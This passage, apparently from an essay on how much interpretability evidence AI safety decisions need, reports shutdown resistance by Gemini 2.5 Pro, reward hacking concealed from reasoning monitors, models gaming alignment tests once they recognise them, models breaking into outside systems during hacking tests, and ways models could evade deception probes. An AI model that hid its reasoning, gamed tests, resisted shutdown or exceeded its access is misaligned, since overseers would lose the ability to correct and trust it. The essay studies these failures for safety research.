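Moving to a larger model is a bigger change. The old probe usually won't fit because the new model's lists of activations are longer, so only the expectation that a similar direction exists carries over. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses experience with earlier models as evidence that its newest ones are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. (Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend.) This is reasonable if the models are similar,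 but Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its case.

Even with the same weights, a model may act differently when it has different instructions or tools, or when it suspects a test. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) warned that awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment, which tests for misaligned behaviour. Findings about a model's internals have the same weakness. If the model recognised every conversation in a probe's training data as a test, the probe may work only when the model thinks it is being tested.

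### Whether internal methods need behavioural tests

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to the common practice of interpreting language models by matching directions or circuits to everyday psychological categories such as beliefs, desires and intentions. They consider these methods too fragile to answer the questions people care about. They want researchers to combine mechanistic tools with severe tests of behaviour across realistic contexts, meaning tests that a claim would probably fail if it were false.

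For example, someone might find a direction that is active when a user appears to be a child, and conclude that the model believes the user is a child. If that conclusion is right, the model should use simpler words and avoid some topics, and should stop doing so when the user turns out to be a teacher quoting a pupil. A direction that only responds to spelling mistakes could pass the first two tests, but would probably fail the teacher test, or a test with an adult who spells badly.

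People who favour internal methods can reply that behaviour is fragile evidence too. A model that recognises tests can behave well in all of them, and testing it in more contexts helps only if it doesn't recognise those as tests. They can add that many findings aren't about beliefs. For example, researchers can test whether removing a direction lowers the refusal rate on a set of 500 requests without settling whether the model believes anything.

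The *AuditBench* results favour Friedman and Duede's side, since varied prompts helped the AI investigator more than the internal tools did. But an investigator could bring out many of the planted behaviours in conversation, so the results are weak evidence about a fault that appears only when the model is confident that nobody is testing it, the case that most worries defenders of internal methods.

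The two sides disagree less than the word "fragile" suggests, because Friedman and Duede want to keep the mechanistic tools. Their advice is most useful for findings about beliefs or intentions. An auditor who is told that a model "intends" something should ask how the model would behave differently in the planned use without that intention.

### Evidence in proportion to the stakes

Nobody can test a finding in every context, so an auditor has to decide how much evidence is enough. Engineers have standards for making this decision about simulations. One is V&V 40, which covers medical devices. ASME's *Modeling and Simulation* summarises its main principle as the more people rely on a simulation as evidence, the more credible it should be. The standard divides the risk into influence, meaning how much the simulation contributes to a decision, and consequence, meaning what happens if the decision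 is wrong. A simulation of blood flow needs little validation if a company uses it only in an advertisement, but far more if the company uses it to show that a pump won't damage blood. NASA's standard for simulations also considers influence and consequence.

The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, extends this approach and asks companies to start with a specific question about the real world rather than about the simulation. For example, "Is the device safe?" is too broad, and a better question is whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loads. Similarly, a company might want to know whether an agent with access to its code will hide a security flaw there, which is a different question from whether a direction inside the model represents deception. An auditor needs an argument that connects the two questions, because a correct answer about the direction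 may not answer the question about the code.

Nobody can simply apply the medical framework to interpretability. Healthcare Purchasing News reports that the FDA's guidance covers simulations based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes standalone machine learning. But a comparable scale might look like this:

| Use of the finding | Cost of an error | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to study next | Some wasted work | The result beats a suitable null model |
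| Adding an alarm to a system with other monitors | Some missed cases, which the other monitors may catch | Error rates on data from the actual use, measured again after each update |
| Concluding that a known fault is gone | The fault reappears in use | Interventions on the version for release, and behavioural tests on new inputs |
| Serving as a main reason to release a powerful model | Serious and perhaps irreversible harm | All of the above, miss rates on varied planted mechanisms, replication by an outside team, and evidence that doesn't depend on the tool |

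An auditor who can't get the evidence required in one row can recommend a use from a higher row, where the finding has less influence on the decision. For example, a probe that isn't good enough to justify releasing a model may still be a useful extra alarm. An engineer would similarly add a laboratory test to avoid relying on a simulation alone.

### Why costlier errors demand more evidence

Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to consider how bad a mistake would be when they decide whether the evidence is strong enough. A simple calculation shows why. Let *A* be the cost of relying on a false finding and *B* the cost of failing to rely on a true one. Relying on the finding has the lower expected cost only if the probability *p* that it is true satisfies

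*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If relying on a false finding would do as much harm as failing to rely on a true one, the probability *p* that the finding is true only has to exceed 50% to justify relying on it. If relying on a false finding would do 99 times as much harm, *p* has to exceed 99%. A researcher and a regulator can therefore agree on *p* after seeing the same experiment and reasonably disagree about whether to act on the finding, because their mistakes would have different consequences.

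It would help if researchers reported only the probability that a finding is correct and let other people decide how to act on it, but researchers make some of these choices during the study. For instance, when they set the score at which a probe counts a token as deceptive, they are choosing how many missed cases to accept to avoid a false alarm. They can reduce this problem by reporting the results for several cut-offs.

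Sullivan argues that when the stakes are higher, researchers should also check more rigorously whether an explanation is faithful to the model. If a reliable interpretability method needs much more computing power than a less reliable one, researchers should use it anyway when an error could do serious social harm. By this reasoning, someone who relies on a patching result for a release decision should run the exact patches rather than estimate their effects from derivatives.

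One of Sullivan's examples is a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained to classify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They presented its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones that depended on facial structure. Saliency maps then showed that the network relied heavily on makeup and hairstyle. Sullivan points out that saliency maps can mislead people, but here they only had to raise a doubt. Wrongly accepting the theory would do more damage than wrongly doubting it, given how much discrimination gay people face, so doubting it requires weaker evidence than accepting it.

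Sullivan writes about when models help people explain and understand the world, and sets deployment aside. She allows that some high-stakes uses may even need less transparency, a possibility she connects with Durán and Formanek. A doctor may reasonably prefer an opaque test with an excellent record to a readable one that fails more often. But if a company gives an interpretability finding as its reason for releasing a model, the finding's faithfulness and the consequences of being wrong about it both matter directly.

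### Finding something and finding nothing

Safety decisions often depend on claims that a model lacks something, such as "this model has no hidden aim". Such a claim covers everything that researchers didn't examine, whereas one good example is enough to support a claim that something is present, such as "this model has a mechanism for recognising tests".

Behavioural tests show how weak this kind of evidence can be even in good conditions. Suppose a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure. To find the highest failure rate *r* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, solve

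(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower that limit to one failure in ten million uses, researchers would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the uses and that the researchers notice every failure. If the tests left out a situation that makes up 1% of the uses, the model could fail every time in that situation, or 100,000 times. If the researchers notice only one failure in five, the limit for the tested situations rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

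Searching a model's internals for a bad mechanism and finding nothing is even weaker evidence if nobody knows how often the tool misses such mechanisms, because researchers then can't calculate an upper limit on the risk. Repeating the search on more prompts may not help, since a sparse autoencoder with no feature for the mechanism will miss it on every prompt. Researchers have to estimate the miss rate from mechanisms they planted, and natural ones may not be equally easy to find.

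Anthropic's search for security incidents is a good example, although it examined transcripts rather than model internals. A set-up mistake gave Claude models access to the real internet during hacking tests that were supposed to be simulated, and the models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts identified three incidents. The scan had left out some transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth.

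Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search identified all four incidents again and found no others as severe. This search provides much better evidence than the first, but four incidents are a small test of sensitivity. A method that catches 47% of incidents would catch all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four before it began. Finding four incidents that earlier searches had missed would have been a harder test.

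### Interpretability in developers' safety reports

Much of Anthropic's August risk report depends on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around Anthropic's oversight. If that is true, the fact that nobody has seen a model secretly sabotage research is good evidence that it hasn't happened, but otherwise the evidence is much weaker. Anthropic lists the possibility that it has underestimated covert capabilities among the report's limitations, along with unexpectedly common awareness of tests and misalignment that appears only in some contexts.

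Interpretability could strengthen a safety case by revealing what a transcript doesn't show. So far, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders have been more useful for showing that something is present in a model than that it is absent. When the descriptions they produce led researchers to suspect faulty training data, the researchers could check the data to confirm it. It is harder to interpret a lack of any sign in the descriptions that Claude suspects a test, because the sampled positions often miss even suspicion that Claude has stated openly.

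In its March review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, which made METR suspect that more remained undiscovered. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It recommended closer study of models' awareness of being tested and of misaligned reasoning that they disguise. Interpretability tools could help with both if researchers measure how often the tools fail to detect each one.

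In October, METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. These judgements cover the case as a whole, so they are not a verdict on interpretability evidence in particular.

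Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though METR states that there were no redactions and that its conclusions did not change. The reviewers agreed because of the models' limited capabilities, which are reassuring only until the next large improvement. After that, a developer needs direct evidence about what its models are inclined to do.

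In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks the field isn't ready to audit such evidence, because there are no agreed methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies don't usually make standardised claims that others could verify or refute. Good scores on alignment tests are ambiguous too, because training may have taught the models to game the tests.

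### When training changes what a measure tracks

Training can change a model so that a measure stops tracking what it used to. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because predicting a storm doesn't change its course.

Developers read the reasoning that models write before they answer, partly to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In one small training run that Google reported, which wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose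 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who had monitored only the words would have concluded that hacking was becoming rarer. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

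Written reasoning may become less informative even without such a mistake. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on data from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

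This makes tools that read activations more valuable, because a model has activations whether or not it writes anything down. But training can spoil these tools in the same way. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception:

training score = reward for the task − λ × probe score

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can improve its score by deceiving less, or by representing deception where the probe doesn't read it. If the probe reads one number in a layer and the signal moves to another, the probe's score can drop to zero without any change in behaviour. The formula doesn't favour honesty over this kind of evasion, so which one training produces depends on which is easier to learn.

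Choosing between finished models by probe score has a weaker version of the same effect. If a developer trains 20 versions and releases the one with the lowest score, it may be picking the version whose deception the probe is worst at detecting. The developer can guard against this by keeping a second tool out of training and selection, then using it to check the final model. But if the model fails and the developer retrains until it passes, the second tool has become part of the selection too, and the developer needs another one.

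## Whether knowledge gained through tools is understanding

A person can know that a finding is true without understanding the model it describes. If a trusted colleague tells an auditor that ablating all three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small does little damage, she knows this but may not know why. If she also learns about the backup heads, she can work out without being told that ablating those as well should do more damage. Being able to go beyond the reported result is much of what philosophers mean by understanding. This ability matters most when people use a model in conditions nobody has tested.

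The auditor may also feel that she understands, whether or not she does. Kuorikoski (2009) argues in *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding* that people who assess simulations often confuse this feeling with understanding. He wants to replace appeals to the feeling with explicit criteria for what is relevant to an explanation.

### How people misjudge what they understand

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, describes experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues in which participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they knew how various devices worked. They then tried to explain them in detail, answered questions that experts consider central, and read a short expert explanation. After each step they rated their original knowledge again. The ratings dropped sharply, and many participants were shocked by how little they had known.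 People judged their knowledge of facts and procedures much more accurately. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that having to explain something unrelated can also expose the illusion of understanding.

Keil suggests that one cause is that people confuse what they already know with what they can work out by looking at the object in front of them. Another is that they grasp what a part does and assume they also know how it does it. Someone who knows what brakes are for may think she knows how the brake lines and pads work. Similarly, a reader who learns that an attention head copies names may think she knows how it copies them.

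Ylikoski suspects that scientists have the same illusion, although Keil's experiments did not test them. Scientists usually have no expert answer to check their own against, and journals give them detailed rules for presenting data but none for presenting explanations. Interpretability researchers are in the same position. When Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts, they were partly reporting a feeling.

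### The auditor and the dashboard

Suppose an auditor is studying when a chat model refuses requests. For any prompt she enters, a dashboard lists the most active features of a sparse autoencoder, such as "weapons" or "fiction", with their strengths. She answers three kinds of question before anyone runs the model to check. Guessing would be right half the time, and her scores, which are invented, are as follows:

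| Question | With the dashboard | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model refuse this prompt? | 92% | 61% |
| Would it still refuse if the user claimed to be a nurse? | 84% | 58% |
| Would it still refuse if researchers switched off the "weapons" feature? | 55% | 52% |

In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski define understanding as the ability to make correct what-if inferences. A person understands more when she can make more of these inferences and make them more precisely. Wrong inferences don't count, even if they feel satisfying. By this standard, the auditor with her dashboard understands a fair amount about how refusals depend on the request but almost nothing about how they depend on the features, because the "weapons" feature may only accompany whatever the model uses. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski add that some inferences are worth more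 than others, so a hundred correct answers about recipes could matter less than one about explosives.

Beisbart uses a longer list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why a thing happened can follow another person's explanation, put it in her own words, and reason from the explanation to the outcome and back, including in slightly different cases. Reasoning backwards is often harder. An auditor could test herself by asking what small change to a refused prompt would make the model answer it. A list of active features may not help her much, because she has to find a cause and not just recognise a pattern.

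In Henk de Regt's view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One test of intelligibility is whether they can see the theory's typical consequences without an exact calculation. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules sees at once that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* groups de Regt's account with others that identify understanding by what people can do.

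An auditor who has to look up every case on the dashboard fails de Regt's test. She would do better if she had learned from it that a fictional setting usually weakens a refusal, and could apply this to a new prompt before checking the dashboard. Since intelligibility depends on skill, an experienced auditor might gain understanding from the same dashboard that gives a novice only predictions.

Johannes Lenhard describes a less demanding kind of understanding, pragmatic understanding, which is the ability to control something without insight into each step. Beisbart cites Lenhard's view that opaque simulations can provide it. In one of Lenhard's examples, physicists simulated a nickel tip pulling away from a gold surface and were surprised to see a thin wire of gold atoms form. They could explore the wire's behaviour by varying the simulation, although nobody could have derived that behaviour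 from the equations by hand.

The auditor doesn't have even this kind of understanding, because her 55% shows that she can barely predict what switching off a feature will do. If she had controls that reliably changed refusals as she intended, Lenhard could say that she understood them pragmatically, even if nobody knew why the controls worked. One could object that anyone can control a room's temperature with a thermostat without understanding the heating. Ylikoski would answer that control comes in degrees. A person who can only turn the dial understands less than one who can also repair the heating.

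Catherine Elgin allows that people can understand things through falsehoods if the falsehoods are close enough to the truth for the purpose. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules take up no space and never attract one another, yet it helps people understand how pressure depends on temperature and volume. The dashboard contains falsehoods too. A feature labelled "weapons" may also respond to kitchen knives, and the list omits whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. On Elgin's view, the auditor can still understand refusals if these errors make no difference to her question. However, physicists know when the ideal gas law fails, for instance when a gas is about to condense, and the auditor similarly needs to know when her labels are unreliable.

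Kuorikoski and Ylikoski insist on truth, but they disagree with Elgin less than it seems. They require correct inferences, which people can draw from a model that contains false assumptions. The 92% in the first row would not be enough by itself for understanding on any of these accounts.

### A person with a tool, and a team

The auditor does little better than guessing when the dashboard is switched off, so it may seem that she was only reading a display and never understood the model. Toon argues in *Where is the understanding?* that requiring understanding to work without tools would rule out much of what people ordinarily call scientific understanding. He imagines Barbara, an aeronautical engineer who is asked about Dutch roll, a motion in which a plane swings from side to side while it rocks. She remembers the relevant principles but has to write equations and sketch the plane to work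 out how they produce the motion. Toon thinks people would say without hesitation that Barbara understands Dutch roll, and he concludes that understanding can extend beyond the head to include pen and paper.

Toon argues that Barbara is not just following a procedure by rote, because she can also deal with new questions, such as what would happen if the wings were swept back. Someone who only followed the steps could not. The same test works for dashboards. A simpler dashboard might have just a red light that came on when the model was likely to refuse. Its user could score 92% on the first question and not know how to start on the second.

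The limits of this kind of understanding are harder to define. Barbara's friend Tom plainly doesn't understand Dutch roll yet, though he has the web address of an online course that covers it. Toon borrows conditions from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who require a device to be reliably available, regularly used, easy to consult and automatically trusted. Tom's course fails these conditions because he would need a long time to find and work through the material.

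The condition of automatic trust fits auditors poorly, since a good auditor doesn't automatically trust her dashboard. The dashboard also differs from Barbara's sheet of paper, which contains only what she wrote on it. The dashboard's features and labels come from trained networks, and anyone who relies on them also relies on any mistakes they contain. Counting the dashboard as part of the auditor's understanding doesn't reduce its error rate.

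Some philosophers agree that people depend on tools but hold that the mind is confined to the head. Toon is inclined to disagree but doesn't claim to settle the matter, and Beisbart leaves open what opacity would mean for an agent made up of a person and a machine. A safety decision doesn't have to wait for an answer. It matters more whether the auditor's dashboard will still be accurate when she needs it, because further training can change what the model's activations represent. What she has learned herself about fictional settings could also go out of date, but she can test it without the dashboard.

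Understanding may also belong to a group. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski think scientific understanding is a community's collective ability to reason about and manipulate what it studies. A team could then understand a model that none of its members understands alone. One person might know the autoencoder's weaknesses, another how the developer trained the model, and a third which requests are dangerous.

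The team still has to put these pieces together. None of the three can answer alone whether refusals will survive the next round of training, and if they can't answer it together either, the team doesn't understand that aspect of the model. Ylikoski points out that a scientist can't tell what her colleagues know from her own sense of understanding, so she often has to rely on their reputation. Outsiders can do better by giving the team written what-if questions and running the model to check the answers.

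### Whether complexity is the obstacle

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that missing evidence connecting deep networks to the phenomena they model limits what scientists can understand through them more than the networks' complexity or opacity does. One of her examples is Schelling's model of segregation. People can learn from it how households' preferences about their neighbours might produce segregation, without knowing whether someone ran it on a computer or with coins on a board. But when Schelling published it in 1971, nobody had shown that real households move for this reason. Sullivan calls such a gap link uncertainty. Until researchers found some limited evidence about twenty years later, the model showed only how segregation could happen. She thinks deep networks are in the same position.

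Sullivan writes about using a model to learn about something else, while an auditor wants to understand the model itself. She accepts that answering a question about how a program works requires knowing how it works. But her idea can also be applied to interpretability, where the target model is the phenomenon and an explanation such as the 26-head circuit takes the place of Schelling's coins. Without evidence linking it to GPT-2 Small, even a simple and readable circuit would show only how a network could find the right name.

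Evidence for the link is not always enough for understanding. Researchers might confirm a circuit of 10,000 features and still be unable to work out what would happen if one of them changed. Beisbart sees the same difficulty in climate simulations. It makes an explanation hard to use rather than doubtful, as Sullivan's obstacle does, so solving either problem can leave the other.

### Parts, wholes and approximations

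Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how the whole AI system works. They criticise a "divide-and-conquer" strategy in which researchers pick a separate explanation method for each situation, such as LIME for a single decision. They recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms, by looking for patterns, dividing the system into functional parts, locating those parts and systematically altering them. This takes more time and labour, but they expect it to help people anticipate how a system will respond to unfamiliar inputs.

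One of their examples is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. People could make it classify an apple as a phone by sticking a label that said "phone" on the apple. A method that highlighted the label would show that it mattered but not why. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and makes similar ones easy to predict. An airport weapons scanner with the same weakness could be dangerous.

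This is a good argument for studying mechanisms, but a weaker one for needing to understand the whole, because understanding one kind of neuron was enough for the researchers. Kästner and Crook could reply that nobody knows in advance which part will matter. That is true, and it is a reason to keep learning more about a model, but it doesn't make partial knowledge useless, in interpretability or in medicine.

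Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network which generalises to new data has internal structure that amounts to an explanation of its behaviour, and that researchers can extract it. An extracted explanation has to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers. For example, someone can get 5,050 by adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time or by multiplying 50 by 101. If a network adds them one at a time, an explanation that uses the multiplication predicts the right answer but is wrong about how the network gets it.

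An explanation must do more than match a network's steps, since a complete list of the network's activations would match them exactly and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to be compressed in a way that helps people understand, unlike the compression in a zip file. Nobody knows whether networks always have such explanations. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's name for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms behind a network's generalisation. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true.

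That seems too strong, because researchers could understand some of a network's algorithms and never understand others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. Méloux and colleagues also found two different algorithms that both matched the neurons in their XOR network perfectly, which is a problem for talk of extracting *the* explanation, since that assumes there is only one.

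Oh (2024) sets a lower standard in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, arguing that approximate explanations can provide justified understanding if researchers state the limits of the approximation and test it. Researchers gain this understanding by going back and forth between the model, the interpretability method, existing knowledge and experiments. For instance, an explanation of a medical model might suggest a hypothesis about a disease, which doctors could then compare with other evidence.

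Oh supports this with a comparison to human experts, who often perform well while giving inaccurate accounts of how they do it. Studies have found that the reasons experts report can differ from what they attend to. The comparison gives us a reason to trust experts' performance but hardly a reason to trust their explanations, and an auditor who reads an interpretability finding is being asked to trust an explanation. Oh's emphasis on testing is more convincing, though Oh applies it to predictive models used in science and does not discuss generative models. Researchers studying a language model have no separate science of the subject to compare the explanation with, but they can intervene on the model and see whether the explanation holds.

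### Whether anyone needs to understand

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, doesn't see a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. The team now starts from a safety goal and chooses a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that should show whether the work is getting closer to that goal.

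In the team's leading example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points out that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

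The team also describes learning from its mistakes. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' reconstruction error and sparsity, but found it hard to tell what the improvements meant. It learned more from practical tasks. For example, the researchers had predicted that classifiers built on a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

Sometimes the team studies a model's behaviour and written reasoning without looking inside it. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and could disable a script that would shut it down. It sometimes did so, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied.

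This is understanding by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard, because the researchers correctly predicted what would happen if the instructions were different. As the team itself says, it has given up only on complete understanding. It counts a correct prediction, or success in finding a model's hidden goal, as a good proxy task.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the two aims don't coexist for long. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and if people judge them against less demanding methods that ignore the model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever does best in the comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand more. A commenter on the team's announcement made a related point, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. The team concedes that this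 might be right and thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity. But it believes too many already do, and recommends checking after about two weeks whether a line of work is making progress.

Joshi and colleagues worry instead about whether success on a proxy task will carry over to anything else. They argue that it will do so only if the evidence rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions like "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic deception. The team recommends continuing to look for ways the proxy could differ from the goal, and testing on different data.

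Joshi and colleagues want researchers to identify the necessary assumptions beforehand. If a researcher is looking for a direction that represents sentiment, but the sentiment in all her texts changes whenever the topic does, an analysis of identifiability would show that she needs texts in which one changes without the other. They accept that methods without such an analysis can be good enough for exploration. For safety-critical uses, they point to past disappointing results, such as edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question.

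A good score is not in itself a reason to expect success elsewhere, but a full account of the mechanism isn't always necessary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. They could expect it to keep working because human bodies change little from one decade to the next. Developers replace their models far more often, and a new model may differ from the old one in ways that matter, so a method's record is a weaker guide. A proof of identifiability doesn't remove the uncertainty either, because somebody still has to check that its assumptions hold where people use the model.

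The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that the demand for causal grounds can be modest. Misbehaviour may have risen from 0% to 8% because the model was less aware of being tested, or because any disturbance of that size makes it behave worse. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by subtracting random directions of the same size and measuring misbehaviour again. If random directions have little effect, the 8% is better evidence of what the model would do when it doesn't suspect a test. But the steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher.
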